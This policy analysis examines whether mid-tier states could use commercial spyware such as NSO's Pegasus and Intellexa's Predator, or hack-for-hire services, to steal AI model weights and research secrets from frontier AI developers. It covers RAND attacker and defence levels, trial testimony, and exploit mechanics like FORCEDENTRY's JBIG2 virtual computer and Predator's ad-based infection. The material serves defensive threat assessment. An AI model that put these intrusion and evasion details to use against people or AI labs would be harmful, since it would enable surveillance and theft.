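# Commercial Spyware and Hack-for-Hire Services as a Route to Frontier AI Developers for Mid-Tier States

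## What governments can buy, and what stealing an AI model requires

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for secretly taking over phones or computers and reading their contents. Governments can also buy the underlying methods for breaking into devices, hire experienced hackers from abroad, or pay a firm to break in and hand over what it finds. A few countries, including the United States and China, run large hacking programs of their own and need this trade least. This trade matters most to mid-tier states, meaning governments that have money and intelligence aims but no program of their own that can routinely find and use unknown software flaws.

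Governments have used these tools against journalists, dissidents and foreign officials as well as criminal suspects. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), hold secrets that a foreign government might value at least as highly as information from those targets. Whether a mid-tier state could buy access to those secrets depends on what the sellers provide and which secrets it wants.

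### Four kinds of purchase

Much of what is on sale relies on exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to make a device do what the attacker wants. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a public patch. Modern phones isolate apps from each other and from the core of the operating system, so attackers usually need an exploit chain, a series of exploits that leads from first contact to control of the device. A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim, not even opening a link.

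A government that wants to read phones but has few engineers will usually license spyware from a spyware vendor (Google's term is "commercial surveillance vendor"). The vendor normally also supplies exploits, servers and technical support. The best-known product of this kind is NSO Group's Pegasus. The customer's own officers choose the targets and operate the system, and the stolen messages and files go to the customer. The customer does not need to understand the exploits, and when a patch closes one, the vendor has to find a replacement. But the customer depends on the vendor, which can end the service. Vendors differ in how much they can see of what their customers do.

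Buying a single exploit leaves far more work to the buyer. The seller may be the researcher who found the flaw or an exploit broker, who buys exploits from researchers or insiders and resells them. The buyer must then supply the other links of the chain, the spyware that runs once the device is open, servers that hide where the data goes, and people who can run all this without giving themselves away. The buyer runs the whole operation and is the only party that holds what it steals. A patch can make the exploit useless overnight. Buying only an exploit suits a government that already has a hacking team and lacks only new flaws to exploit.

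Foreign staff can be that team. They are typically former employees of a stronger country's intelligence service, often hired through a contractor. They bring experience that a licence doesn't include, such as how to choose a way into a network and stay there unnoticed for months. They operate the tools, alone or beside local officers. The stolen data normally stays on the client agency's systems, although the hired operators see much of it as they work. The agency may keep using what they built and taught after their contracts end.

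A client of a hack-for-hire firm needs no technical skill. The client names a target, and the firm carries out the intrusion itself and delivers the stolen data. Because the firm holds the data first, the client has to trust that the material is genuine and that the firm won't keep a copy or sell it again.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, divides the market slightly differently. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*, the NCSC used three categories in 2023: hacking-as-a-service, hackers for hire, and trade in attack components, including zero-day exploits. These roughly match the licence, the finished intrusion and the exploit. None of the three obviously covers hired foreign staff, so official figures on the market probably miss that route.

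The maker and the buyer may also never meet. *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of intermediaries by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes brokers and resellers as essential to the supply chain and finds that their opacity leaves a gap in current policy.

### How many governments have bought

In April 2023 the NCSC estimated that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns "Cybersecurity Naivety" Must End* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency's figure was around 100, more than half the world's states. UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, which relays a Politico story on the same announcement, adds that bankers and wealthy executives have increasingly become targets. This matters more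 to AI companies than the number of countries buying spyware, because it means customers have begun to target people in business as well as political opponents.

The 2023 figure includes any government that bought at least once in ten years, so a country that took a short licence in 2014 and let it lapse counts the same as one that hacks phones every day. If the NCSC counted the same way in 2026, the total could hardly have fallen. The rise to 100 would then reflect first-time buyers, or older buyers that British intelligence had not noticed by 2023, and would not mean that hacking had increased by a quarter.

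Press accounts differ on what the 2023 figure includes. Digital Watch applies it to spyware from hacking-as-a-service companies, while IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says* also includes hackers-for-hire.

The number of countries that have bought these tools also doesn't measure skill. Annabel W, who leads an NCSC assessment team, writes in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, a 2024 post on the agency's blog, that its analysts had asked whether to judge how sophisticated a product is, how well it does what the buyer needs, who has it and uses it, or how easily others could get it. They decided that all of these mattered. A count of buyers leaves out the quality of the product, which varies a lot. According to the IET article, the NCSC judged some commercial tools to be as effective as some that states build for themselves.

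DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) reports that 14 of the 27 European Union countries had bought from NSO Group alone, so many of the buyers are not mid-tier states looking for a shortcut. It also reports that one company's threat researchers traced half of the zero-day exploits they discovered to spyware vendors, and that the Atlantic Council, DFRLab's parent body, mapped connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. Some of the firms have raised money from private investors and venture capital, according to *Proliferation of Foreign Commercial Spyware Drives Increasing Counterintelligence Risk* (2023), a paper from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The NCSC expected the sector to keep growing, and nothing in the Atlantic Council's later count suggests otherwise.

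### Weights, research secrets and employees

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A government that stole the weights would get the model's abilities without paying to train it, and could use them without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

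A thief would still need computers to run the model and would have to know its architecture, the structure fixed before training begins. RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture. The bigger obstacle is the size of the weights, which take up terabytes for a frontier model. Copying that much data out of a building or across a network is easier to notice and block than stealing a document.

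Research secrets have no such protection. These are the training methods, code and design knowledge that a developer holds in documents, messages and people's heads. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and notes that some of the most important would fit into a short conversation. They are very valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

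Whether stolen weights or a stolen training method is worth more depends on who steals them. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that a newer one will soon surpass. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress this condition, and it matters especially for mid-tier states, few of which train frontier models. Such a state might get more from a finished model than from a method, though it could still use the method to fill a particular gap or pass it to a richer ally or customer.

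Employees are a different kind of target because a government usually wants their phones as a means to something else. An employee's phone may hold research secrets in messages and meeting notes. It may also contain passwords, or private facts that an intelligence service could use to recruit or blackmail its owner. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the most pressing threat to research secrets. The phone will almost certainly not hold a frontier model's weights, and how much it would help a government reach them is a separate question. A report that spyware "reached an AI company" could therefore mean anything from access to one engineer's text messages to the theft of a model.

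### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How well a developer must defend itself depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, introduced five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe attackers, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe the defences that should stop them. The people, time and money in each row are rough upper limits for an operation at that level.

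| Attackers | People, time and budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill; several days; $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most OC2 operations |
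| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer means and significant access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and more; a year; $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most OC4 operations |
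| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most OC5 operations |

RAND deliberately made the wording more cautious towards the bottom of the table. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

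At SL2, one of the lower levels, the weights stay on servers and never on laptops. Staff log in for sensitive work with a hardware security key, a physical device whose response works only on the genuine site, so a phishing page cannot reuse it. SL2 does not address insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses them by cutting the number of people with access to the weights and making those people work through software that is hard to copy from. RAND notes that these measures also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's device, which is what commercial spyware lets its user do.

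A security level is meaningful only if the asset it protects is specified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five attacker levels to research secrets but set out separate defences for them. A company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2, in which case an attacker who couldn't steal the weights could still steal the secrets.

RAND's scale ranks operations, not countries, by their resources and capability, and its levels are thresholds on a continuum. It also assumes that an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. That assumption is a poor fit for a government that rents part of its capability. For example, an agency with ten competent officers, $10 million to spend and a licence for zero-click phone spyware would belong at OC3 by headcount and OC4 by budget. It may perform as well as a leading intelligence service against a phone,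 but its ten officers' own skills would limit what it could do against a well-run server network.

Budgets are also hard to compare. RAND observes that a state with a mature hacking program pays far less for each new attack than the capability cost to develop. A vendor offers its customers a similar saving by spreading research costs across all of them. Even a modest state also has things that no criminal gang can buy, such as legal cover at home and the power to tap its own telephone networks, and RAND places many foreign intelligence agencies at OC4. The OC definitions don't explain how to rate a state that combines rented capabilities with its own, and the rating may be different for an attack on an engineer's phone than for one on a server that holds model weights.

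## NSO Group: phone spyware sold as a government service

The public knows more about Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, than about any other rented hacking capability, largely because WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019. The case forced NSO executives to explain under oath how they install, price and repair the product. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, published transcripts of video testimony from the trial (Meta, 2025).

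### From the server room to the target's phone

A new Pegasus customer first has to prepare a server room. Ramon Eshkar, a senior vice president at NSO, testified that the company's deployment team sends the customer requirements for space, electricity and cooling, then visits to check that they have been met. The team installs the servers, loads and tests the software, and sets up a remote connection to NSO's operations centre. The servers run the console that the customer's officers use, and they store the data Pegasus collects.

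NSO also has a department called "white services" that anonymously opens accounts, including WhatsApp accounts tied to phone numbers, and buys services. Eshkar said the aim was to distance the customer from the environment it works in, so that nothing exposes the operation.

The licence limits how many phones the customer can watch at once, but the customer can reach many more people over the years by replacing old targets with new ones. Polish prosecutors allege that their country's former government used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022 (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*).

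Operating the console takes little skill. An NSO employee testified that the customer only had to enter the target's phone number and the system did the rest, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *NSO, Not Government Clients, Operates Its Spyware*. Yaron Shohat, the chief executive, said in Meta's transcripts that he had never seen the console offer a choice between zero-click "vectors", NSO's word for methods of getting Pegasus onto a phone. He said customers don't care which one they use as long as they get the intelligence.

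Once Pegasus is on the phone, it can download all of the user's data. The operating system was the only exception Eshkar could think of, and he said the same had been true in 2018 and 2019. Starks (2026) notes in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that spyware of this kind can also record the screen or take over the microphone. People at an AI company discuss research secrets aloud, so access to the microphone could be more valuable than the files.

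The customer also pays for repairs when an installation vector stops working. In December 2018 a change at WhatsApp caused every installation through Hummingbird, a family of vectors, to fail. Eshkar recalled at least one such breakdown in which NSO waited until its research department got Hummingbird working again. It failed again in May 2019. Eshkar told colleagues that staff were informing customers and withdrawing the vector, since any new attempt would fail and leave a trace, and that the company would now work on the "next solution to come".

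### Prices in the trial record

Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, gave the prices for 2018 to 2020 from memory. According to Meta's transcripts, the standard price for 15 simultaneous targets in Europe was around $7 million. That price covered only "triggered" vectors, which apparently need the target to do something, such as open a link. "Covert" vectors cost another $1 million to $1.5 million. NSO had none to sell in 2013, so it later offered them to older customers as an upgrade. The right to use Pegasus outside the customer's country added perhaps $1 million to $2 million.

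A mid-tier state targeting an American AI company would need the foreign option and would probably want covert vectors, since the company's staff are likely to be wary of strange links. At Gil's prices, the package would have cost between $9 million and $10.5 million. That is close to RAND's budget for an OC4 operation, though RAND's budget covers a large team with many skills, while the licence covers only access to 15 phones at a time. Gil also agreed that some customers had potentially paid more, and the testimony played to the jury did not establish how long a licence lasted.

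Selling the same exploit to many customers pays well. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* puts NSO's profit from a single WhatsApp flaw at $40 million. Tamir Gazneli, who ran research and development at NSO, testified that the company had broken into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post's report from the trial. NSO is sizeable but not on the scale of a national intelligence agency. Shohat said that it occupied the top five floors of a 14-floor building, according to *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*.

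### FORCEDENTRY, a zero-click attack on the iPhone

In 2021 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured an NSO exploit that an attacker was using against a Saudi activist. It shared a sample with Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, where Beer and Groß (2021) worked out how the exploit worked. Apple had already fixed the flaw it used that September.

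The attack came through iMessage, so the attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. To make animated GIFs loop endlessly, the phone processed every incoming GIF before showing the message. This processing happened outside BlastDoor, a sealed-off area that Apple had built for handling messages safely. The phone also ignored the ".gif" extension and detected the format from the file's contents, so a fake GIF could reach more than 20 image decoders, some of them obscure and very complex.

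NSO's fake GIF was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. JBIG2 saves space by storing one copy of each letter shape and redrawing it wherever the letter occurs. The phone's decoder counted the stored shapes using a 32-bit number. NSO's file pushed the count past its maximum, so it restarted from a small value. The decoder then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. This overwrote the recorded size of the page, so the decoder's checks no longer stopped it from drawing outside the page. Commands for drawing pixels could then read and change other parts of the phone's memory.

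NSO still had to find its way around that memory, which normally takes a program, and an image decoder doesn't run programs. But JBIG2 can combine pixels using logical operations such as AND and XOR, and a computer can be built from enough of these. NSO's engineers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to make a small virtual computer inside the decoder, with its own registers and a 64-bit adder. It searched the phone's memory and ran the first steps of the escape from the restricted process into the rest of the phone, without giving the owner any reason to suspect anything.

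Beer and Groß called FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. They judged that NSO's capabilities rivalled those that experts had thought only a handful of states possessed. Their assessment is the best evidence that a mid-tier state can buy phone access as good as a leading power's. However, it is an expert opinion about an attack on iPhones and does not cover attacks on a company's servers.

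Apple has since added protections that make Beer and Groß's claim that the only defence against a zero-click exploit was not using a device too pessimistic as a long-term forecast, but NSO stayed in business after Apple fixed that one exploit. In September 2023 Apple had to issue an emergency update against another NSO zero-click chain, BLASTPASS, which worked on the latest version of the iPhone's software. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) found that, like FORCEDENTRY, it hid a malicious image in an iMessage attachment under a misleading file name and used a flaw in an unusual compression method. Beer later received crash logs from phones that attackers had targeted in November 2023, two months after the patch, presumably hoping that some owners hadn't updated.

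### WhatsApp's lawsuit

NSO built a modified version of the WhatsApp app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), NSO's clients could use it to send files that led to the installation of Pegasus. The files travelled through WhatsApp's own servers, as ordinary calls and messages do. Heaven, one of the installation methods that worked this way, was NSO's first zero-click method for a broad range of Android phones. Shohat agreed that this coverage was a significant milestone.

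In 2019 NSO's customers used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to send malware to about 1,400 devices, though not every attempt led to an infection. Court documents described by CTech list 1,223 targets in 51 countries. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, writes in *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* that NSO kept using WhatsApp after WhatsApp sued it.

NSO argued that a Californian court had no jurisdiction over it. Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this in December 2024, partly because Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. NSO had also failed to hand over the code in a usable form, offering to show it only to Israeli citizens in Israel. As a sanction, the judge assumed that NSO had chosen the Californian servers on purpose. She found NSO liable under federal and Californian hacking laws and for breach of WhatsApp's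 terms.

American judges dismissed suits by other victims: journalists in El Salvador, a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean and an Egyptian citizen. Hamilton thought the key difference was where the plaintiffs came from and lived. A frontier AI developer based in California would be much better placed to sue than most Pegasus victims.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages that October to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. NSO therefore owes about $4.4 million, which is less than the standard price of one European licence and roughly a ninth of what CTech says NSO earned from the flaw.

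The injunction that Hamilton issued on the same day could hurt NSO more than the damages. It bars NSO from developing, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission, and from creating WhatsApp accounts, directly or through others. NSO must also destroy its code that depends on WhatsApp. The injunction covers only WhatsApp, so Pegasus can still reach phones by other routes, as it did with FORCEDENTRY.

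Even this order has been difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new messages with malicious links. A Meta investigator declared that he had found 23 new accounts with technical and behavioural signs of NSO testing, but Meta kept most of the details secret. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October because the evidence wasn't "clear and convincing", though she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026) quotes her as writing that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now objected that disclosure would show NSO, foreign intelligence services and criminals how platforms detect spyware. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason. An AI company that traced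 an attack to NSO would also have to choose between winning in court and protecting its detection methods.

NSO has appealed against the liability findings, the injunction and the damages to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in May 2026 that supports holding spyware companies liable. The parties were still submitting written arguments at that stage, according to the institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The injunction was still in force when Hamilton ruled on contempt in October.

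### The block on American numbers

NSO has long maintained that its customers cannot use Pegasus against American phone numbers. If true, this would protect most employees of American AI companies from Pegasus. But *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that NSO confirmed during the trial that it had targeted an American number as a test. Pegasus can evidently attack such phones, and the block is a restriction that NSO imposes by choice and can lift.

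NSO's block applies to US phone numbers, so it would not necessarily protect an American using a foreign number. In 2021 attackers hacked the iPhones of nine US State Department employees in Uganda, probably with FORCEDENTRY, according to HotHardware's *NSO Zero-Click Malware Pwns Your iPhone With A Virtual CPU*. The employees reportedly used Ugandan numbers. If so, the block could have worked as NSO described and still let a customer read the officials' phones.

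An engineer in London who works for an American AI company and has a British number would be just as exposed. A researcher who travels with a local SIM card might be too, depending on how NSO applies the restriction. FORCEDENTRY could also reach a target through an Apple username, which has no country code, and nothing public explains how a block on phone numbers would apply to usernames.

BLASTPASS reached the phone of someone who worked for a Washington-based civil society organisation with offices abroad. The case shows that a Pegasus customer reached an American institution through one member of staff. It doesn't prove that the block failed, because the Citizen Lab's description, which Beer quotes, gives neither the person's location nor the phone's country code.

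### Infections in Serbia

Pegasus still works. In September 2026 the Citizen Lab reported that someone had used a zero-click Pegasus exploit on a Serbian student activist's phone between December 2025 and January 2026. Starks describes this as the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the Citizen Lab had confirmed by forensic examination. Apple's updates have since blocked the exploit.

A second case followed in October. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) finds with high confidence that an attacker used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the student protests. Apple warned Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated corruption, that someone had targeted his phone. The Citizen Lab treats such warnings as strong evidence of an attack with commercial spyware, but this one doesn't establish that the spyware was Pegasus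 or that the attack succeeded.

The Citizen Lab confirmed these infections but did not establish who ordered them. Investigators seldom can, and NSO's anonymous accounts and servers are partly meant to prevent it. The Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation and its partners had found at least 14 people targeted with spyware in 2026, around the March local elections. Amnesty International confirmed that two of the targets' devices contained a different program, NoviSpy, and suspects that Serbian authorities install it while detaining a device's owner.

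NoviSpy is a cheaper way than Pegasus to read a phone if the police can take the phone from its owner for an hour. A foreign government would rarely get that chance with an AI engineer in San Francisco unless the engineer visited the country. Pegasus is worth millions of dollars to such a government because it can infect phones remotely.

### What NSO can see: the Polish allegations

A government that steals secrets through Pegasus may be sharing them with NSO. On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that the owner of Pegasus "had full access" to the information Poland's previous government had collected with the spyware. The targets included Tusk, members of his family and his lawyer.

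NSO did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026), but it has denied such claims for years. In 2024, when WhatsApp argued that NSO itself operated the spyware, an NSO spokesman replied that only clients operated the system and that neither NSO nor its employees had access to the intelligence the system gathered.

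Tusk is not a neutral source, since his political rivals ran the previous government, but his allegation rests partly on a technical analysis. In October 2026 Polish prosecutors published the conclusions of the country's Internal Security Agency, which had examined how the anti-corruption bureau used Pegasus. Smalley's *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (2026) reports that the manufacturer kept exclusive control of the module that infected phones, and that the bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. According to the prosecutors' statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *Poland's PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026), the stolen data left Poland through a worldwide network of anonymising servers, which NSO managed and the bureau had no control over.

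These findings fit the testimony in the WhatsApp case. Eshkar said the collected data sat on servers at the customer's premises, but he also described the remote connection to NSO and the anonymous infrastructure the company set up. The data can pass through NSO's network on its way there. NSO's claim that clients alone operate the system is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

It is less certain that NSO's staff read anything. Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026) cites the prosecutors as the source of the claim that NSO had access. Strong encryption between the phone and the customer's servers could still have prevented NSO from reading the data as it crossed the company's network. The prosecutors said the Polish bureau had no means of independently verifying how the system acquired, transmitted and stored data.

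Tusk had also accused NSO in October of working with Israeli intelligence services. A government that used Pegasus against an AI company might therefore reveal its targets to NSO, and perhaps to Israel, and let them obtain the same secrets. NSO could also end the service. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* reports that NSO has cut off ten customers, and it might well cut off another for attacking a major American company.

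### Ownership and US trade restrictions

NSO is an Israeli company that has had American owners. Francisco Partners, a private equity firm in San Francisco, owned it until February 2019. Gazneli testified that NSO used the firm's capital to develop the vectors behind the WhatsApp attacks, according to The Record. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought a controlling stake. The company is still based in Israel and needs Israeli export licences for its sales.

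American sanctions on NSO continued under its new owners. In November 2021 the United States put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that severely restricts American companies' business with it. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The restriction matters because NSO has relied on American technology. In November 2020, for example, it kept Pegasus code on a server rented from Amazon. But the list doesn't forbid foreign governments from buying Pegasus, and the student's phone in Belgrade was infected more than four years after NSO was listed.

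## Intellexa: a sanctioned vendor that kept selling

Intellexa, a competitor of NSO, is a loose group of companies across Europe and the Middle East that sells phone spyware called Predator. Predator depends far more than Pegasus on getting the target to open a link, but one customer tried it on members of the US Congress. Several governments kept using Predator after the United States sanctioned Intellexa in 2024.

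### A shifting group of companies

Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, founded Intellexa. The group's Predator spyware began at Cytrox, a North Macedonian firm that later joined it. Amnesty International's *The Predator Files* (2023) describes Intellexa and the Nexa group as an alliance with companies in at least 11 countries, including Greece, Ireland, France, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The companies kept changing their names, and the exact ties between them remained secret. Intellexa nonetheless advertised itself as an "EU based and regulated company".

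Trade records give some idea of how the products reach customers. In *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, Vögele (2025) of the security company Recorded Future identified PULSE FZCO, registered in a Dubai free zone, as a likely front for shipping them. PULSE's website advertises protection from cyber threats. In October 2023 PULSE sent goods to Botswana's intelligence directorate, and about a month later Recorded Future saw the first Predator activity linked to Botswana.

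In the same month, PULSE sent hardware and software worth about $12.4 million to a Kazakh importer that had previously brought in surveillance equipment for the state. The paperwork described the goods in general terms, such as a "data analysis" system, so the sum is a poor guide to the price of Predator. But the shipments suggest that a government can take delivery without dealing openly with Intellexa.

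### Links, networks and advertisements

Predator works on iPhones and Android phones. It can read messages in encrypted apps such as Signal, collect emails and stored passwords, and turn on the microphone. The data passes through a chain of anonymising servers to a server in the customer's country. Much of this detail comes from internal documents, sales brochures and training videos that leaked from Intellexa. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses a selection that Amnesty checked for three media partners.

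A July 2020 document describes how Predator avoids notice. Before sending data, the spyware checks the battery level, whether the phone is charging and whether it is on Wi-Fi. It normally sends files last. A module called the guard deletes Predator in predefined situations to protect it from forensic investigators.

To infect a phone, the operator usually has to persuade the target to open a link. The link loads a page containing an exploit for the phone's browser, and further exploits take over the rest of the device. *Intellexa's Predator Exploit Chain* (Frielingsdorf) describes a 2023 iPhone exploit chain that used flaws in Safari's browser engine, the operating system's core, and CoreTrust, which checks that software comes from an approved source.

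Intellexa gave its program two signatures to get past CoreTrust. The first came from an ordinary App Store app and satisfied the check. Intellexa used the second to claim permissions that no normal app has. Frielingsdorf, who writes for the phone security company iVerify, found no link between the app's developer and Intellexa, which could have copied the app's signature.

A malicious link fails if the target ignores the message, and a suspicious target may pass it to investigators, who can then expose the operation. A zero-click exploit such as NSO's FORCEDENTRY avoids both problems, but Vögele writes that there are no confirmed cases of Predator using a fully remote one.

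Intellexa instead developed ways of making a phone open the link by itself. Some work only at close range, such as Triton, which attacked the radio component of certain Samsung phones. Mars and Jupiter insert the link while the target is browsing the web. Mars works only when the target visits an unencrypted website, and few of those are left. Jupiter extends the method to encrypted domestic sites for which the customer holds valid security certificates. Both require the cooperation of the target's mobile operator or internet provider. A government can often demand this of domestic companies but could hardly ask it of an American one.

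Intellexa's Aladdin system is designed to infect phones through online adverts. When someone opens a page with advertising space, advertisers' systems automatically bid for the space and the winner's advert appears. Aladdin's operator tries to win the auction when a particular person opens a page, in order to show them a malicious advert. According to Intellexa's internal material, seeing the advert is enough to infect the phone.

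The difficulty is recognising the target's phone. Intellexa designed Aladdin to use the phone's public IP address, which a government can get from its own country's mobile operators. An email address or advertising ID might also work if the advertising network supports it. Amnesty says Aladdin could reach phones anywhere in the world, but a customer would find it much easier to use in its own country.

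Researchers disagree about whether anyone has used Aladdin. In December 2025 Vögele knew of no reports of it in real attacks, while Amnesty International believed that working Predator systems had supported it in 2024. Google had seen a few Intellexa customers use malicious adverts to identify users and redirect chosen ones to exploit servers, according to extracts from its blog post in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025). Google and its partners identified companies that Intellexa had created to enter the advertising business, and the partners closed those companies' accounts. Google's observation of the redirects is the best evidence that customers have tried infection by advert, though it doesn't prove that the exploits worked.

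Google found that one-time links sent through encrypted messaging apps were still the main way of delivering Predator. They are probably also the most practical way for a foreign government to target an engineer in San Francisco. If so, ignoring links from strangers would protect that engineer much better against Predator than against Pegasus.

### Links to members of Congress

Between February and June 2023, an account on X (formerly Twitter) sent Predator links to at least 50 social media accounts. Amnesty International found that these belonged to 27 individuals and 23 institutions. The targets included UN officials, the president of Taiwan, members of the European Parliament, academics and think tanks.

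It also targeted American politicians. The Hill reports that posts containing the links tagged Representative Michael McCaul and Senators John Hoeven, Chris Murphy and Gary Peters. The account also targeted CNN and three of its journalists. Many of the links imitated articles from real news outlets.

The evidence that the links led to Predator is strong. Google confirmed to Amnesty that its own research had tied the web addresses to Predator. The Citizen Lab investigated separately and agreed with Amnesty's findings, according to the Sun Journal.

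The evidence about who sent them is more circumstantial. Amnesty and its media partners found signs that the Intellexa alliance had sold surveillance products to Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security. Mizzima reports a sale of €5.6 million in 2020, close to NSO's standard European price. The operator's targets appeared to match Vietnamese government interests. Google told Amnesty's partners that it associated the campaign with "a government actor in Vietnam".

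Google's judgement matters most because it concerns the operator as well as the tool. A sale in 2020 doesn't show who was using the product three years later, and other governments could have been interested in some of the same people. Amnesty concluded only that Vietnamese agents, or people acting on their behalf, "may be behind" the campaign. The public evidence does not identify the officer or unit that ran the account.

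Amnesty did not report that any phone had been infected, and Mizzima noted that it was unclear whether any attempt had succeeded. Aides often run politicians' social media accounts, so a click might have exposed an aide's phone rather than the senator's.

The campaign was also clumsy. The posts were public, so the researchers who track Predator's web addresses could see them. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab said attacking people over Twitter was "a terrible idea" and called the operators reckless. The account vanished after journalists questioned executives at Cytrox and Intellexa, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone at the vendor warned the customer. Whoever ran the account had very expensive software but apparently lacked the skill to use it discreetly.

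This is nevertheless the closest public case of a mid-tier state aiming rented spyware at Americans at institutions in the United States. The American officials whose iPhones were hacked in 2021, by contrast, were working in Uganda. A government willing to target US senators would probably not hesitate to target employees of an AI company. It could also send one engineer a private message about something they were expecting, which would be much more effective than the X account's approach.

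Intellexa evidently did not stop its customer from sending links to Americans. The posts alone can't show whether Predator's servers were set up not to infect American phones.

### Google's findings on zero-days and targets

Phone makers' patches have not kept Intellexa out for long. Google's threat researchers have documented 70 zero-days since 2021 and attribute at least 15 of them to Intellexa, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. Google considers it one of the most prolific vendors, and possibly the most prolific, in using zero-days against mobile browsers. The count includes only flaws that researchers caught. Because it starts three years before the US sanctions, it is weak evidence of how Intellexa has fared since then.

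Intellexa may not have found all these flaws itself. Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware* (2025) reports that Google believes the iPhone exploits came from an outside supplier, although Vögele considers the origin of Intellexa's exploits unclear. If Google is right, that supplier could still sell to others after Intellexa closed.

In December 2025 Google warned all of the several hundred accounts it knew Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023. The accounts were in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola, Egypt, Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia and Tajikistan. Like Apple's warnings, these don't show that an attack succeeded. Google didn't present the seven countries as a complete list, so the absence of the United States is only weak evidence that customers didn't target Americans.

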